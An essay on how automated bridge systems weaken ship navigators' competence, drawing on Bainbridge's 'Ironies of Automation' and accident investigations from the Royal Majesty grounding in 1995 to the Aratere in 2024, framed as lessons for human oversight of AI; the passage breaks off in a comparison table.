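# Automation and the Loss of Navigators' Competence at Sea: Evidence and Lessons for Human Oversight of AI

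## How a ship is navigated and what automation has taken over

Marine navigation means establishing where a ship is and directing it safely to its destination. On a merchant ship, this is the job of the officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation for a set period, usually four hours. For most of the twentieth century, these officers found the ship's position themselves with a compass, a sextant, a paper chart and, later, radar. Most now supervise electronic systems that find it for them, and they have to notice and correct those systems' faults. People in shipping have long asked whether officers who rarely navigate by hand can still do so. The question now also matters to overseers of AI. An overseer is anyone responsible for detecting and correcting an automated system's errors.

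Officers hold their certificates under STCW, the international convention that sets minimum training and certification standards for seafarers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, maintains the convention and its detailed Code. *Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* defines a standard of competence as covering "knowledge, understanding and demonstrated skill". Under the Code's chapter on watches, *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the officer of the watch represents the master (the captain) and has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation.

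### Finding a position by hand

Near a coast, the officer looks for charted landmarks, such as lighthouses or headlands. The officer sights one across the compass to find its direction, or bearing, and draws that direction on the chart as a line through the landmark. The ship is somewhere on that line. A bearing of a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. A position worked out from observations like these is called a fix. Officers take a third bearing as a check, because the three lines won't meet at a point if one bearing is badly wrong. Radar gives distances instead. If a headland is six miles away, the ship is somewhere on a circle around it with a six-mile radius, and two or three such circles cross at the ship's position. Out of sight of land, officers measured the height of the sun and stars with a sextant.

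*Piloting*, a chapter of the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, gives the pace of this work in confined waters. A trained team measures, records and plots three bearings in no more than 30 seconds, and repeats the fix every three minutes. The navigator spends most of the interval interpreting the result: how far the ship has strayed from its track, what the current is doing, which hazards lie ahead. At every fix the navigator also compares the depth under the ship, from the echo sounder, with the depth on the chart. If several minutes go by without a fix, the advice is to consider slowing or stopping. (This is a routine for a full team. An officer alone on a cargo ship's bridge with a lookout could hardly keep it up.)

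Between fixes the officer relies on dead reckoning, which means estimating position from the last known position, course, speed and time. *Dead Reckoning*, another chapter of the manual, gives the example of a ship that has a fix at 0800 and steers 095° at 15 knots. A knot is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour, so the navigator marks the 0900 position 15 miles along the course line. The method makes no allowance for wind, current or bad steering, and its error grows until the next fix. The chapter therefore recommends drawing a circle around each estimate, with a radius that increases with the time since the fix. If the fix is accurate to half a mile and other errors could add as much as 2 miles each hour, the radius is 2.5 miles after one hour and 4.5 after two.

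The crew also keeps a lookout, by eye and ear as well as by instrument, both to prevent collisions and to check the ship's position. Under the watchkeeping standards, the officer must call the master at once if land, a navigation mark or a particular depth fails to appear on time or appears unexpectedly.

### What the equipment does now

A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, calculates the ship's position from satellite radio signals. A gyrocompass, which finds true north with a gyroscope rather than a magnet, supplies the heading, the direction the bow points. A speed log measures the ship's speed. All three send their data to the Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position live on an electronic chart.

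IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), which become compulsory for equipment installed from 2029, require these connections and set out the alerts. An alarm sounds if the ship strays from its planned route by more than a limit the officer has chosen. Another can sound if the ship is about to pass too close to the safety contour, the depth line that ECDIS treats as the edge of safe water. The user also sets this contour, which otherwise defaults to 30 metres. Officers therefore now make part of their judgement about danger when they choose these settings, often hours before the settings are needed.

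Steering has two levels of automation. A heading control system, the ordinary autopilot, keeps the ship on a preset heading, according to the British Standards Institution's *Ships and marine technology heading control systems*. The autopilot may work with a track control system, which adjusts the heading for drift so that the ship follows a planned line over the ground.

According to *ECDIS*, the Bowditch chapter on electronic charts, a navigation team fixes the ship's position every three minutes, while an electronic chart does so every second and at least ten times as accurately. The officer still plans the route, chooses the settings, keeps a lookout, avoids other ships and checks the equipment. *Introduction to Marine Navigation*, Bowditch's opening chapter, describes the navigator as a "system manager" but says that proficiency in the older methods remains essential.

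The watchkeeping standards are fairly demanding on paper. They require the officer to determine the error of the standard compass at least once a watch, test the autopilot manually at least once a watch, and compare the ECDIS position with an independent source "at appropriate intervals", which leaves the timing largely to the officer. An independent source is one that does not share the failure being looked for. Two GPS receivers will show the same wrong position if both pick up the same false signal. IMO's standards call for a second position source whenever possible, preferably of a different type, and for a warning when ECDIS loses its position input. But a receiver that keeps sending plausible wrong positions does not trigger that warning, because the input has not been lost. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after a fault of roughly this kind.

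The UK Hydrographic Office (2025), in guidance written with a marine insurer, lists checks that can expose a false position: taking manual fixes on known objects, overlaying the radar picture on the chart, comparing dead reckoning with the satellite position, and comparing charted depth with the echo sounder reading. These checks are all old manual methods or similar to them.

### A one-degree error

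Suppose the gyrocompass has an error of 1°. The autopilot holds what it registers as 090°, due east, while the bow really points to 091°. At 15 knots the ship covers 60 nautical miles in a four-hour watch. Leaving wind and current aside, its distance from the planned line is then

60 × sin 1° ≈ 1.05 nautical miles,

or nearly two kilometres. In open ocean that is nothing. Beside a shoal it is enough to wreck the ship.

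| Observation after four hours | What the officer finds | Does it single out the compass? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead reckoning from gyrocompass and speed log | Nothing wrong: the estimate falls on the planned line | No |
| GNSS position against the planned line | Ship about a mile to one side | No, a cross-current of a quarter of a knot looks the same |
| Radar ranges from charted points | Ship about a mile to one side | No |
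| Gyrocompass bearings of landmarks | Ship about a mile to one side, with bearing lines that do not quite meet | Partly |
| Echo sounder against charted depth | A mismatch, if the seabed slopes or has distinct features | No |
| Direction of the sun against its calculated direction | Compass reads 1° wrong | Yes |

Dead reckoning fails here because it uses the faulty compass. Bearings use it too, but at five miles a 1° error shifts a bearing line by only about 160 metres, so the fix still shows that the ship is a mile out of place. An officer who compares that fix with the dead reckoning can tell that something has pushed the ship sideways, but not what. As the Dead Reckoning chapter points out, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the errors and cannot separate them. An officer with no fix would have no reason to suspect anything, because the chapter's rule of thumb gives a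 circle of uncertainty 8.5 miles in radius after four hours.

With GNSS working and the off-track limit set at half a mile, the alarm would sound after a little under two hours. Under track control, however, the system detects the deviation and corrects the heading, which keeps the ship on track. Every position check then looks normal, and the compass error looks like one degree of ordinary drift. Only the compass check reveals the error. If the satellite signal fails and the ship falls back on dead reckoning, the error has its full effect again.

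### The parts of competence

The example also shows that "competence" is too broad a term for the separate abilities an overseer needs. Knowledge is understanding that a gyrocompass can be wrong and that dead reckoning carries its error forward. Manual skill is being able to take bearings, or the sun's direction, and work them out correctly. Fault recognition is noticing that something is wrong, such as a lighthouse that isn't where it should be or water that isn't the expected depth. Fault diagnosis is finding the cause, in this case by telling a bad compass from a current. Taking over means steering and navigating without the faulty equipment in time to avoid danger.

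An officer can have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, an officer may plot a perfect fix whenever an examiner asks for one, yet go through a watch without wondering whether the screen is right. Examinations are better at detecting a lack of knowledge or manual skill than a failure to recognise a problem, because candidates already expect one. If an alarm works and the officer still heeds it, the officer no longer has to notice the problem unaided, but must still diagnose it. Many false alarms cause alarm fatigue, a weaker or slower response.

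### Decayed, never learned, or not used

An officer may fail to check a position for at least three reasons, which writers on the subject often do not distinguish. The officer's skill may have decayed through lack of use, or the officer may never have learned it properly. The officer may also have the skill but not use it, out of trust in the equipment, pressure of other work or habit. In each case the chart has no bearings on it, so an observer cannot tell which reason applies.

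Different evidence is needed to tell whether officers have lost a skill, never learned it, or have it but don't use it. Showing decay requires testing the same people before and after a period of little practice, or at least having a good record of what they could once do. People whose skill has decayed should also relearn it faster than beginners learn it. Testing officers soon after they qualify would help show whether they ever learned the skill. The UK's *MIN 653 Deck Oral Exam Syllabus* (2024) still lists the ability to fix a ship's position by the sun and stars, but a pass shows only that a candidate satisfied an examiner on one day. If officers have a skill but don't use it, they will perform well when asked, but observers aboard will find that they seldom use it unasked.

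Comparing older officers with younger ones is an easy way to study the loss of competence, but it shows much less than it seems to. If the older group does better, its members may have learned more to begin with or practised more since. If it does worse, the cause could be lost skill, age, or a test that resembles the younger officers' recent coursework. Accident reports can show that nobody made a check without showing whether anybody could have made it.

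These problems have different remedies. Refresher practice helps when skills have decayed, and better initial training helps when they were never learned. Neither helps much when an officer can take a fix but sees no reason to.

### Bainbridge's argument

Each of the three problems can also lead to the next. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this happens. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

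Operators need skill to take over from automation, and skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at manual control, and unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Yet people take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Knowledge also depends on practice, because people retrieve what they use often and properly understand what they have tried out. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

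People also struggle to monitor automation. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators must therefore rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer who copies the satellite position onto a paper chart every hour can do the same. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control, much as track control hides the faulty compass.

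The paper gives only limited support for conclusions about ships. It is short and contains more argument than evidence. The studies it cites on manual control compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than tracking how anyone's skill fades, and it gives no rate of loss. According to the paper, the skills likely to fade most are refinements of timing and force, which matter less in plotting a bearing than in steadying a chemical process. Ships are also slow, taking four minutes to cover a mile at 15 knots, and in open water an officer who is unsure can usually slow down and think.

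A manual fix can be less accurate than GNSS and still be a useful check on it, as long as it is good enough to show that the ship is, say, a mile from its displayed position. This means that one of Bainbridge's hardest points is also weaker at sea. Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes better decisions than a person, that person cannot check them.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise manual control for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that wasn't possible. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge half expected plant managers to laugh at the first suggestion. A navigator near a coast can practise in a few minutes without switching anything off, by taking a fix by hand, which also checks the satellite position.

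## Accident investigation: the grounding of the Royal Majesty in 1995

On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the marked traffic lanes that lead to Boston. Nobody was hurt, and tugs pulled the ship off the next day. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the main account of the accident, ruled out bad weather and fatigue as causes. Qualified officers on a nearly new ship had more than 33 hours to notice a fault and several working instruments that could have exposed it.

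### From a loose cable to the shoal

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June. The navigator, one of three watch officers, had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" order. At 12:52 the cable to the GPS antenna came loose on the roof of the bridge. The signal returned for a couple of minutes at 13:09 and then disappeared for good. The investigators worked this out from an automatic log, which from then on showed courses of 197° and 0° while the ship was steering about 336°. They never found out why the cable had separated. It ran unprotected across the roof, where someone could have tripped on it, and the crew had painted over it at least twice.

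The GPS receiver dated from the 1980s, before satellite coverage was complete, so its makers had designed it to continue from its last position by dead reckoning when it lost the satellites, using the gyrocompass and the speed log. It signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for about a second, like a wristwatch, and showed the letters DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no satellite solution) on a small screen. It also changed a marker in its data from "valid" to "invalid" and closed a switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter sent two months after the accident, places the receiver on a chart table about 15 feet behind the console where the officers worked.

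The autopilot, made by another company, STN Atlas, took its positions from this receiver. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver that had lost its satellite signal to send blank positions or none at all, and they had not programmed the autopilot to read the validity marker. It therefore treated the dead-reckoned positions as satellite fixes and steered to keep them on the planned line, while wind and current pushed the ship west-southwest.

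The ship grounded at 22:25 on 10 June, about 33.5 hours after the cable first separated. The average drift was therefore

17 nautical miles ÷ 33.5 hours ≈ 0.5 knots.

The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind would also have pushed against the ship's tall sides. At an average speed of nearly 19 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot has the same effect as steering about a degree and a half off course.

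### Why the position alarm stayed silent

The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It kept its own dead-reckoning estimate and compared this with the receiver's position. If the two were more than 200 metres apart, a loud alarm sounded at the console. Once the receiver had also fallen back on dead reckoning, the comparison was between

autopilot's estimate = last satellite position + movement by gyrocompass and speed log

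and

receiver's position = last satellite position + movement by gyrocompass and speed log.

Neither calculated position included the drift, so both had the same error and the difference between them stayed close to zero, whether the ship was 200 metres or 17 miles off its line. A second alarm, for straying more than 200 metres from the planned line, also did not sound, because the autopilot was keeping the false position on that line.

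Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues (2003), in *A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident*, drew a chart of the causes by asking, for pairs of facts, whether one would have happened without the other. They traced the silent alarm to the shared gyrocompass and speed log. There was a further dependence. As Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, point out, the autopilot regularly reset its own estimate to the receiver's position. Two positions that separate at half a knot take about 13 minutes to get 200 metres apart. If the resets came more often than that, the alarm would have missed a slow divergence even between independent sources. It was good at catching sudden jumps. (A false satellite signal that moved the position gradually could get past it too.)

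In earlier months, the ship's own structure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals. When that happened, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually sounded, so the officers learned to expect to hear an alarm when GPS failed. The company largely fixed the problem by moving the antenna in February 1995.

Like the autopilot, the officers compared positions that came from the same source. The master required an hourly position on the paper chart, but the officers copied it from the GPS receiver, so the chart would always agree with the electronic map. That evening the master also asked whether the second officer had seen a buoy called BB. The second officer had not, but said yes, and later testified to having "checked the GPS and was on track", so the master mistook a GPS position for a sighting.

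Loran-C, a backup electronic positioning system that used radio signals from stations on land, did not share the fault. Its receiver also sent positions to the autopilot, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and never compared the two receivers' positions.

### The cues the officers missed

The table sets out the cues in NTSB's account, with the part of competence that each one called for.

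| When | Cue | What the officers did | What it called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:52 | One-second chirp from the GPS receiver | Nobody noticed it | Fault recognition |
| From then on | "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver's screen | Copied the position shown beside the letters | Fault recognition |
| From then on, increasingly | Loran-C position far from the GPS position | Made no effective comparison | Knowledge that the backup was independent; fault recognition |
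| 10 June, about 19:20 | A buoy in the expected place that nobody had identified by eye | Took it for BA, the buoy at the entrance to the lanes | Fault recognition |
| From about 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights, to port | Acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing | Fault recognition, then diagnosis from the chart |
| By 21:45 | No sign of BB, the next buoy | Told the master it had been seen | Fault recognition; knowledge of when to call the master |
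| Evening | Nantucket, beyond the edge of the radar picture | Left the radar on its 6-mile range | Fault diagnosis |
| Last hours | Water much too shallow for the traffic lanes | Did not display the depth | Knowledge of the alarm setting; fault recognition |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead | Acknowledged the report but did nothing | Fault recognition; taking over |

Depth was the plainest cue. The officers normally set the echo sounder's alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting they used in harbour to stop it sounding constantly. At 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The water was abnormally shallow over the last three hours, according to the NTSB's urgent letter, so an officer watching the depth could have noticed even earlier. The officers could display the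 reading on the console by pressing a button.

The mistake about the first buoy is much easier to forgive. The chief officer picked the buoy up on radar about when and where BA should have appeared, and the glare of the setting sun then hid it from view. It was probably AR, which marks a wreck 15 miles from BA on a bearing of 248° (west-southwest). At half a knot, the ship had by then drifted about 15 miles in the same direction, so AR appeared nearly where BA should have been. The chief officer's real failing was that he did not tell the master, or the second officer who took over at 20:00, that nobody had identified the buoy by eye.

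The chief officer's testimony about Loran-C conflicts with the other evidence. He testified that he compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the Loran-C position about a mile to the southeast. By then it should have been about 14 miles to the west-southwest. Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer must have misread it, misremembered it or not made the comparison. Even a one-mile difference should have led him to question the positions, because the navigator expected the two systems to agree within about 500 metres near the American coast.

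The crews of two fishing boats also saw the ship in the wrong place and tried to radio it at about 20:45. The NTSB did not blame the second officer for failing to respond, because the calls were not urgent, were mixed with conversation in Portuguese, and gave a position far from where he thought the ship was.

At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the other radar at its 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. After checking the position in the chart room, the master ordered the rudder hard right. The ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

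### The official cause

NTSB gave four parts to the probable cause:

- the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge system;
- the company's failure to train them adequately in those features and in what automation meant for managing the people and equipment on the bridge;
- deficiencies in the system's design and implementation, and in the procedures for operating it;
- the second officer's failure to take corrective action after several cues that the ship was off course.

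It added two contributing factors: inadequate international standards for training officers for such bridges, and inadequate international standards for designing, installing and testing the equipment.

Critics have faulted these findings for opposite reasons. *When Technology Leads Us Astray* (2007), a paper on human error, uses the report as an example of investigators examining designers and technology less carefully than the people at the scene. Jim Austin, a former naval navigator, complains in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* that the board concentrated on automation and almost ignored basic navigation.

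The recommendations do not fit the first complaint well. Of the 28 new ones in the 1997 report, 18 concern equipment and only eight concern training or watchkeeping. The board wanted bridge systems to take positions from several independent receivers, compare them and alert the crew to large differences. It also wanted critical alarms to sound until someone silenced them, and manufacturers to examine how each system could fail. Austin's complaint is also overstated, since several of the board's conclusions concern poor watchkeeping. The board asked the company to make sure officers checked their position against landmarks and depths, but it did not recommend refresher practice in taking a fix by hand.

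### Is "overreliance" just hindsight?

Hindsight makes it easy to say that the officers relied too much on their equipment. Lützhöft and Dekker do not discuss the word "overreliance", but they object to the reasoning behind it. They argue that a list of what the officers should have done does not explain why they did something else. They start from "local rationality", the principle that people do reasonable things given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. They also distinguish between data that was available and data that an officer could realistically observe. The letters DR were on the screen for most of the voyage, but they were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, and the officers had come only to read those figures.

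For most of the voyage I think this is simply right, and the board's own findings support it.

The board found that the officers probably did not know the position alarm's limitation, yet it still called their reliance on the alarm inappropriate. Lützhöft and Dekker reasonably ask why anyone installs a warning system if officers may not rely on it. Their argument about Loran-C, that comparing two sets of figures without plotting them takes real mental effort, is less convincing, because the difference became large enough for anyone to see without a chart. According to Austin's article in Professional Mariner, the two longitudes moved steadily apart, eventually by about 25 minutes of arc.

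An inspector aboard could have made the same criticism before the accident, so it does not depend on hindsight. While the antenna cable was still intact, the inspector could have seen officers copy GPS positions onto the chart as a supposed check on GPS. The master's written procedures, already posted on the bridge, told officers to positively identify all relevant navigation marks and to call the master about any missing or unexpected mark. Even the autopilot's manual described the navigator as an "overseer" who might lose interest in a system that never failed, and the manufacturer suggested automating the overseeing too.

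Lützhöft and Dekker argue that people quickly explain away an odd event, as the second officer did when he supposed that the radar had missed the buoy. This is plausible for one cue, but their claim that "there were no warnings" is hard to accept. By 21:45 the lookouts had reported unexpected lights, the buoy had not appeared, and the master was asking about it. Even a small doubt about the GPS was reason enough for the second officer to display the depth or change the radar range, since either would have taken seconds.

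"Overreliance" is therefore a fair description of the second officer's last two hours on watch. It also describes how the whole bridge, including the master, worked the day before, under procedures that never required comparing GPS with Loran-C. But it does not explain why the officers trusted the system so much. Their limited training and their experience of GPS failures that were easy to notice explain more.

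### Lost skill or unused skill?

The officers appear to have had skills that they did not use. Most of the missed checks required very little manual skill. Any qualified officer can press a button for the depth, read a second receiver or change the range of a radar. The officers also knew what DR and SOL meant and had seen the letters before. Once the ship veered, the master needed only a few minutes to find its position.

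The officers' careers also make skill decay an unlikely main cause. The master had been at sea for 32 years and the chief officer since 1971, and none of the officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge. The chief officer had spent 30 of the last 36 months aboard, perhaps long enough for some skills to fade. But the second officer, who missed the most cues, had joined only six weeks before the accident. That is little time for this ship's automation to have eroded any skills, although earlier ships may also have had GPS.

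The officers had never learned some of the skills they lacked. The second officer trained on the job for three weeks, alongside other duties and without a syllabus or examination. The company had not bought the manufacturer's course. The NTSB concluded that the second officer probably had very little experience of recognising and handling malfunctions, because he had learned the system in routine conditions. An officer who has never learned that an alarm compares two related positions cannot judge how much to rely on the alarm not sounding.

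The investigation did not measure how well any officer could fix a position by hand, so its findings do not rule out that some avoided it because they had become slow at it.

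## Accident investigations: groundings since 2008

The Royal Majesty's officers had a safe route but were relying on a false position. Since ECDIS spread through the merchant fleet, investigators have repeatedly found the opposite problem, in which the display shows the ship's position correctly but the route crosses a shoal. A manual fix would not reveal this error, because it would agree with the display. An officer could prevent the grounding by checking the chart along the route, or by looking out of the window and working out what the lights ahead are marking. In groundings linked to satellite jamming, by contrast, the position itself is false.

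### Unsafe routes, accurately followed

The chemical tanker Ovit ran aground at 04:34 on 18 September 2013 on the Varne Bank, a shoal in the Dover Strait, while carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy. It floated off on the rising tide less than three hours later with superficial damage. The ship carried no paper charts, and the route on its electronic chart system (ECDIS) ran straight over the bank. The *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), gives the history of that route.

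The third officer, on a first contract since qualifying, had planned the route alone. The second officer was still formally the navigator but had expected to leave the ship in Hamburg, resented having to stay, and gave no help. The master gave no guidance and did not look at the route before sailing. The third officer checked the route by scrolling along it and zooming in on each leg, but missed the Varne Bank. The ECDIS's own route check did list a risk of grounding there. When the inspectors showed that page to the ship's officers after the accident, the officers took the words "no alarms" near the bottom to mean that the route was clear, but the words referred to the data coming into the system.

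The alarm settings were no better. The safety contour was still at the default of 30 metres, although the ship's managers had a formula for choosing it. The formula allows for squat, the amount by which a moving ship sinks deeper in the water:

(7.9 m draught + 1 m squat) × 1.5 = 13.35 m.

Given a suitable safety contour value, ECDIS would have used the next deeper line on the chart, 20 metres. The contour was instead set at 30 metres, a line Ovit had already crossed once that night without harm, so crossing it again meant little. The limit for straying off the route was zero, which made that alarm equally useless. Someone had also set the system never to highlight dangers ahead, which on this model almost certainly disabled the contour alarm altogether. The speaker did not work either, perhaps because the installer never configured it or because somebody tampered with it later. The officers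 had used a silent ECDIS for a considerable time and had not reported it.

The chief officer took over the watch at 02:30 without looking along the route. He sat facing the screens and used ECDIS only to check that the ship was on its route, with a 1:350,000 chart loaded although one at 1:45,000 was available. When MAIB reconstructed the approach in a simulator, the lights of the buoys on either side of the bank came into view at five miles, which would have given him 25 minutes' warning. The lookout, a cadet with binoculars, saw flashing white lights ahead but did not mention them. An alarm went off at Dover Coastguard 23 minutes before the grounding, but an unqualified and unsupervised operator, who was talking to another ship at the time, cancelled it.

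The chief officer of Ovit took 19 minutes to realise that the ship had run aground. When an engineering alarm sounded three minutes after the grounding, he concluded that the ship had broken down. At 04:49 the coastguard suggested that he might be on the Varne Bank. He replied that he had an engine problem and gave the depth of water under the keel as about 10 metres. He did not zoom in on the chart and see the shoal until about 04:53. His first guess was reasonable, but a working echo sounder was connected to the ECDIS, and checking it would have shown him that he was wrong.

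The second officer of the cargo ship Muros was a much more capable user of ECDIS. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), the master told her to change the route when she arrived to take over the watch shortly before midnight on 2 December 2016. She used the mouse to drag four waypoints westwards. The new route crossed Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, where the charted depth was well under 5 metres and the tide added 1.2 metres. The ship drew more than 6 metres. The master left the bridge without seeing the new route.

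She did check the line by eye. On the small-scale chart it seemed to pass close to Cross Sand, a shoal further south, so she zoomed in, and a more detailed chart showed it more than a mile clear. At Haisborough Sand the line looked about as close, and she assumed that it was clear there too and only looked close because of the small-scale chart. MAIB repeated her check on the same model of ECDIS and found that the 10-metre contour lay in different places on the two charts and was less accurate on the small-scale one.

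When she saved the route, ECDIS listed about 3,000 warnings, including one about the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The list covered the voyage from berth to berth, and she closed it, assuming that most of the warnings concerned the harbours at either end. She knew she could run the check on a single leg but preferred to rely on her eyes.

Muros crossed the 10-metre contour at about 02:18, half an hour before it grounded. Two minutes after the crossing, the second officer noticed that the ship had lost a knot of speed, which puzzled her because the wind and sea had not changed. She did not connect the loss with shallow water, which slows a ship, and the crew had switched off the echo sounder after leaving port. The function that searches for dangers ahead of the ship was inactive, and its settings were protected by a password that the officers reportedly did not know. Somebody had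 also silenced the audible alarm using software that normally only service engineers open, and the crew considered the quiet an advantage. MAIB also suspected that the second officer was barely alert and may have fallen asleep for short periods. If she did, the last half-hour is poor evidence about either her skill or her trust in the screen.

Other ships have gone aground in much the same way. In May 2008 the CFL Performer ran onto the same sand after its chief officer adjusted the route in ECDIS and gave the change only a cursory check. None of that ship's officers had any ECDIS training, whereas the officers of both Muros and Ovit had all taken a general course and another on their own model. Ovit's master had learned little from his training because he was embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers. *Navigation Safety* (2021), a bulletin from the Australian Maritime Safety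 Authority, describes the loss of the container ship Kea Trader off New Caledonia in 2017. Its crew had also made a small change to the route, and the symbol for an isolated danger appeared to lie clear of the track when the display was zoomed in. In 2020 the Kaami struck a shoal off the west coast of Scotland even though a local fishing boat had warned the crew. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* concluded that the compulsory courses had not taught them to use ECDIS safely.

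These cases involve only a few ships, and courses may well have prevented other groundings. But holding the certificates does not guarantee that an officer has the skills they certify.

### A pier missing from the chart

On the morning of 9 May 2022, the cruise ship Radiance of the Seas struck one of the new mooring dolphins, free-standing structures to which ships tie up, at a pier in Sitka, Alaska. This was a contact rather than a grounding. The chart was at fault because the cruise terminal had extended the pier by 395 feet in 2021 without telling the agency that updates American charts. The NTSB's *Contact of Cruise Ship Radiance of the Seas* (2023) puts the damage to the pier at $2.1 million.

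In announcing its findings, NTSB (2023) blamed "overreliance on an electronic chart", much as it had blamed overreliance in the Royal Majesty case. The crew had radars and cameras but used only ECDIS to judge where the pier was. Fixing the ship's position by hand would not have helped, because that position was never in doubt. Overlaying the radar image on the chart should have helped, because radar shows the pier's actual position, which can differ from the surveyed position on the chart.

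The boatswain was also watching the obstacle, the northernmost dolphin, from the stern and called out accurate distances to it as the ship turned. The master took these to be the clearance the stern would have when it swung past. The bridge had a correct independent observation but misunderstood it because the master and boatswain had never confirmed which distance was being measured.

"Overreliance" fairly describes docking a large ship using one source of information while others were available but unused. The master's trust in the chart is easier to excuse, because it was an official chart and the people who knew it was wrong were ashore. The NTSB named the terminal's failure to report the error as a contributing cause, and advised crews to ask local pilots whether a port's chart is accurate.

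### Steering that did not respond

Two New Zealand ships ran aground in 2024 with the autopilot steering them towards land. Both crews noticed almost at once that something was wrong, unlike the officers of Ovit and Muros.

HMNZS Manawanui, a navy ship, was surveying uncharted water beside a reef off Samoa on 5 October. It had azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer the ship as well as drive it. The officer of the watch used the autopilot on straight runs and manual control for turns. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the ship's voyage recorder:

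- 18:13:08 (approximately): the ship goes back to autopilot on a heading of 340°, towards the reef.
- 18:14:47: the officer moves the thruster controls to turn right. The ship holds its heading.
- 18:15:20: an ECDIS alarm starts to sound. Nobody mentions it.
- 18:15:57: the officer tells the supervising officer that there is no steering to starboard.
- 18:17:00: the officer has ordered full power astern, but the thrusters are still pushing the ship ahead.
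- 18:17:59: the ship strikes the reef at about 10.7 knots.
- 18:27:40: the crew disengages the autopilot and regains control.

The thrusters were working, but with the autopilot engaged they did not follow the direction the officer set. The extra power apparently took effect, since the ship sped up. The ship hit the reef three minutes and 12 seconds after the first failed turn. The first step on its emergency card for a thruster failure was to switch to manual, and nobody followed it. All 75 people aboard got off before the ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

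According to the court's reading of the recorder, the officer had steered two turns manually in the 14 minutes before the grounding, so lack of practice at the switch itself cannot explain the mistake. The crew blamed a thruster failure, as Ovit's chief officer had blamed an engine failure, and then looked for ways to cope with it. Having other officers step in did not help much. The captain arrived before the impact, and an officer with the navy's endorsement for that ship took over the thruster controls after it, yet almost ten minutes passed before somebody asked about taking the ship "out of auto".

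The court nevertheless found serious gaps in training. Neither the captain nor the supervising officer held the endorsement for the ship. The officer of the watch did, but the court found him ineligible for it because he had not completed the required courses. The person who planned the survey was not qualified to do so, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan for it into the ship's electronic chart. The navy had no authoritative list of the qualifications that each post required. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists training and experience among 12 contributing factors. I would give the missing courses some weight, since a crew drilled in thruster failures might have consulted the card. But the endorsed officers were slow too, which suggests that the missing courses don't fully explain the accident.

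The grounding of the ferry Aratere is a clearer case of a crew never having learned something. The ship left Picton on the evening of 21 June 2024 with a new steering system. *Final Report MO-2024-204* (2026), by New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC), gives the grounding site as Titoki Bay. The autopilot held a list of programmed turns. According to 1News' *Aratere crew not fully trained in new steering system before grounding* (2026), the officer steering pressed "execute" expecting a correction of 3°. But the ship had already passed the point for that turn, so the autopilot began the next one, of 34°, towards the shore.

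On the ferry *Aratere*, the helmsman, the officer of the watch and the night master each pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel hard to port, but the new steering system did not give up control. It would do so only if both steering consoles had the same rudder command or if someone held the button down for five seconds. Otago Daily Times' *Aratere grounding began with autopilot mistake* reported from the interim findings that nobody on the bridge knew this. At 13 knots, the ship would have travelled only about 33 metres in those five seconds. The crew regained manual steering 44 seconds before the grounding, too late to turn away. TAIC's *Ferry grounding reveals risks when safety critical upgrades overlook operational impacts* attributes the crew's lack of knowledge to the upgrade project, which had not fully identified what would change for the people steering.

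### The cases compared

| Ship | What the officers could have seen | Safeguards that failed | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovit, 2013 | The bank on a detailed chart; its buoy lights for 25 minutes | Master's check of the route; ECDIS route check, misread; contour alarm; coastguard warning | Planning and monitoring; diagnosis once aground |
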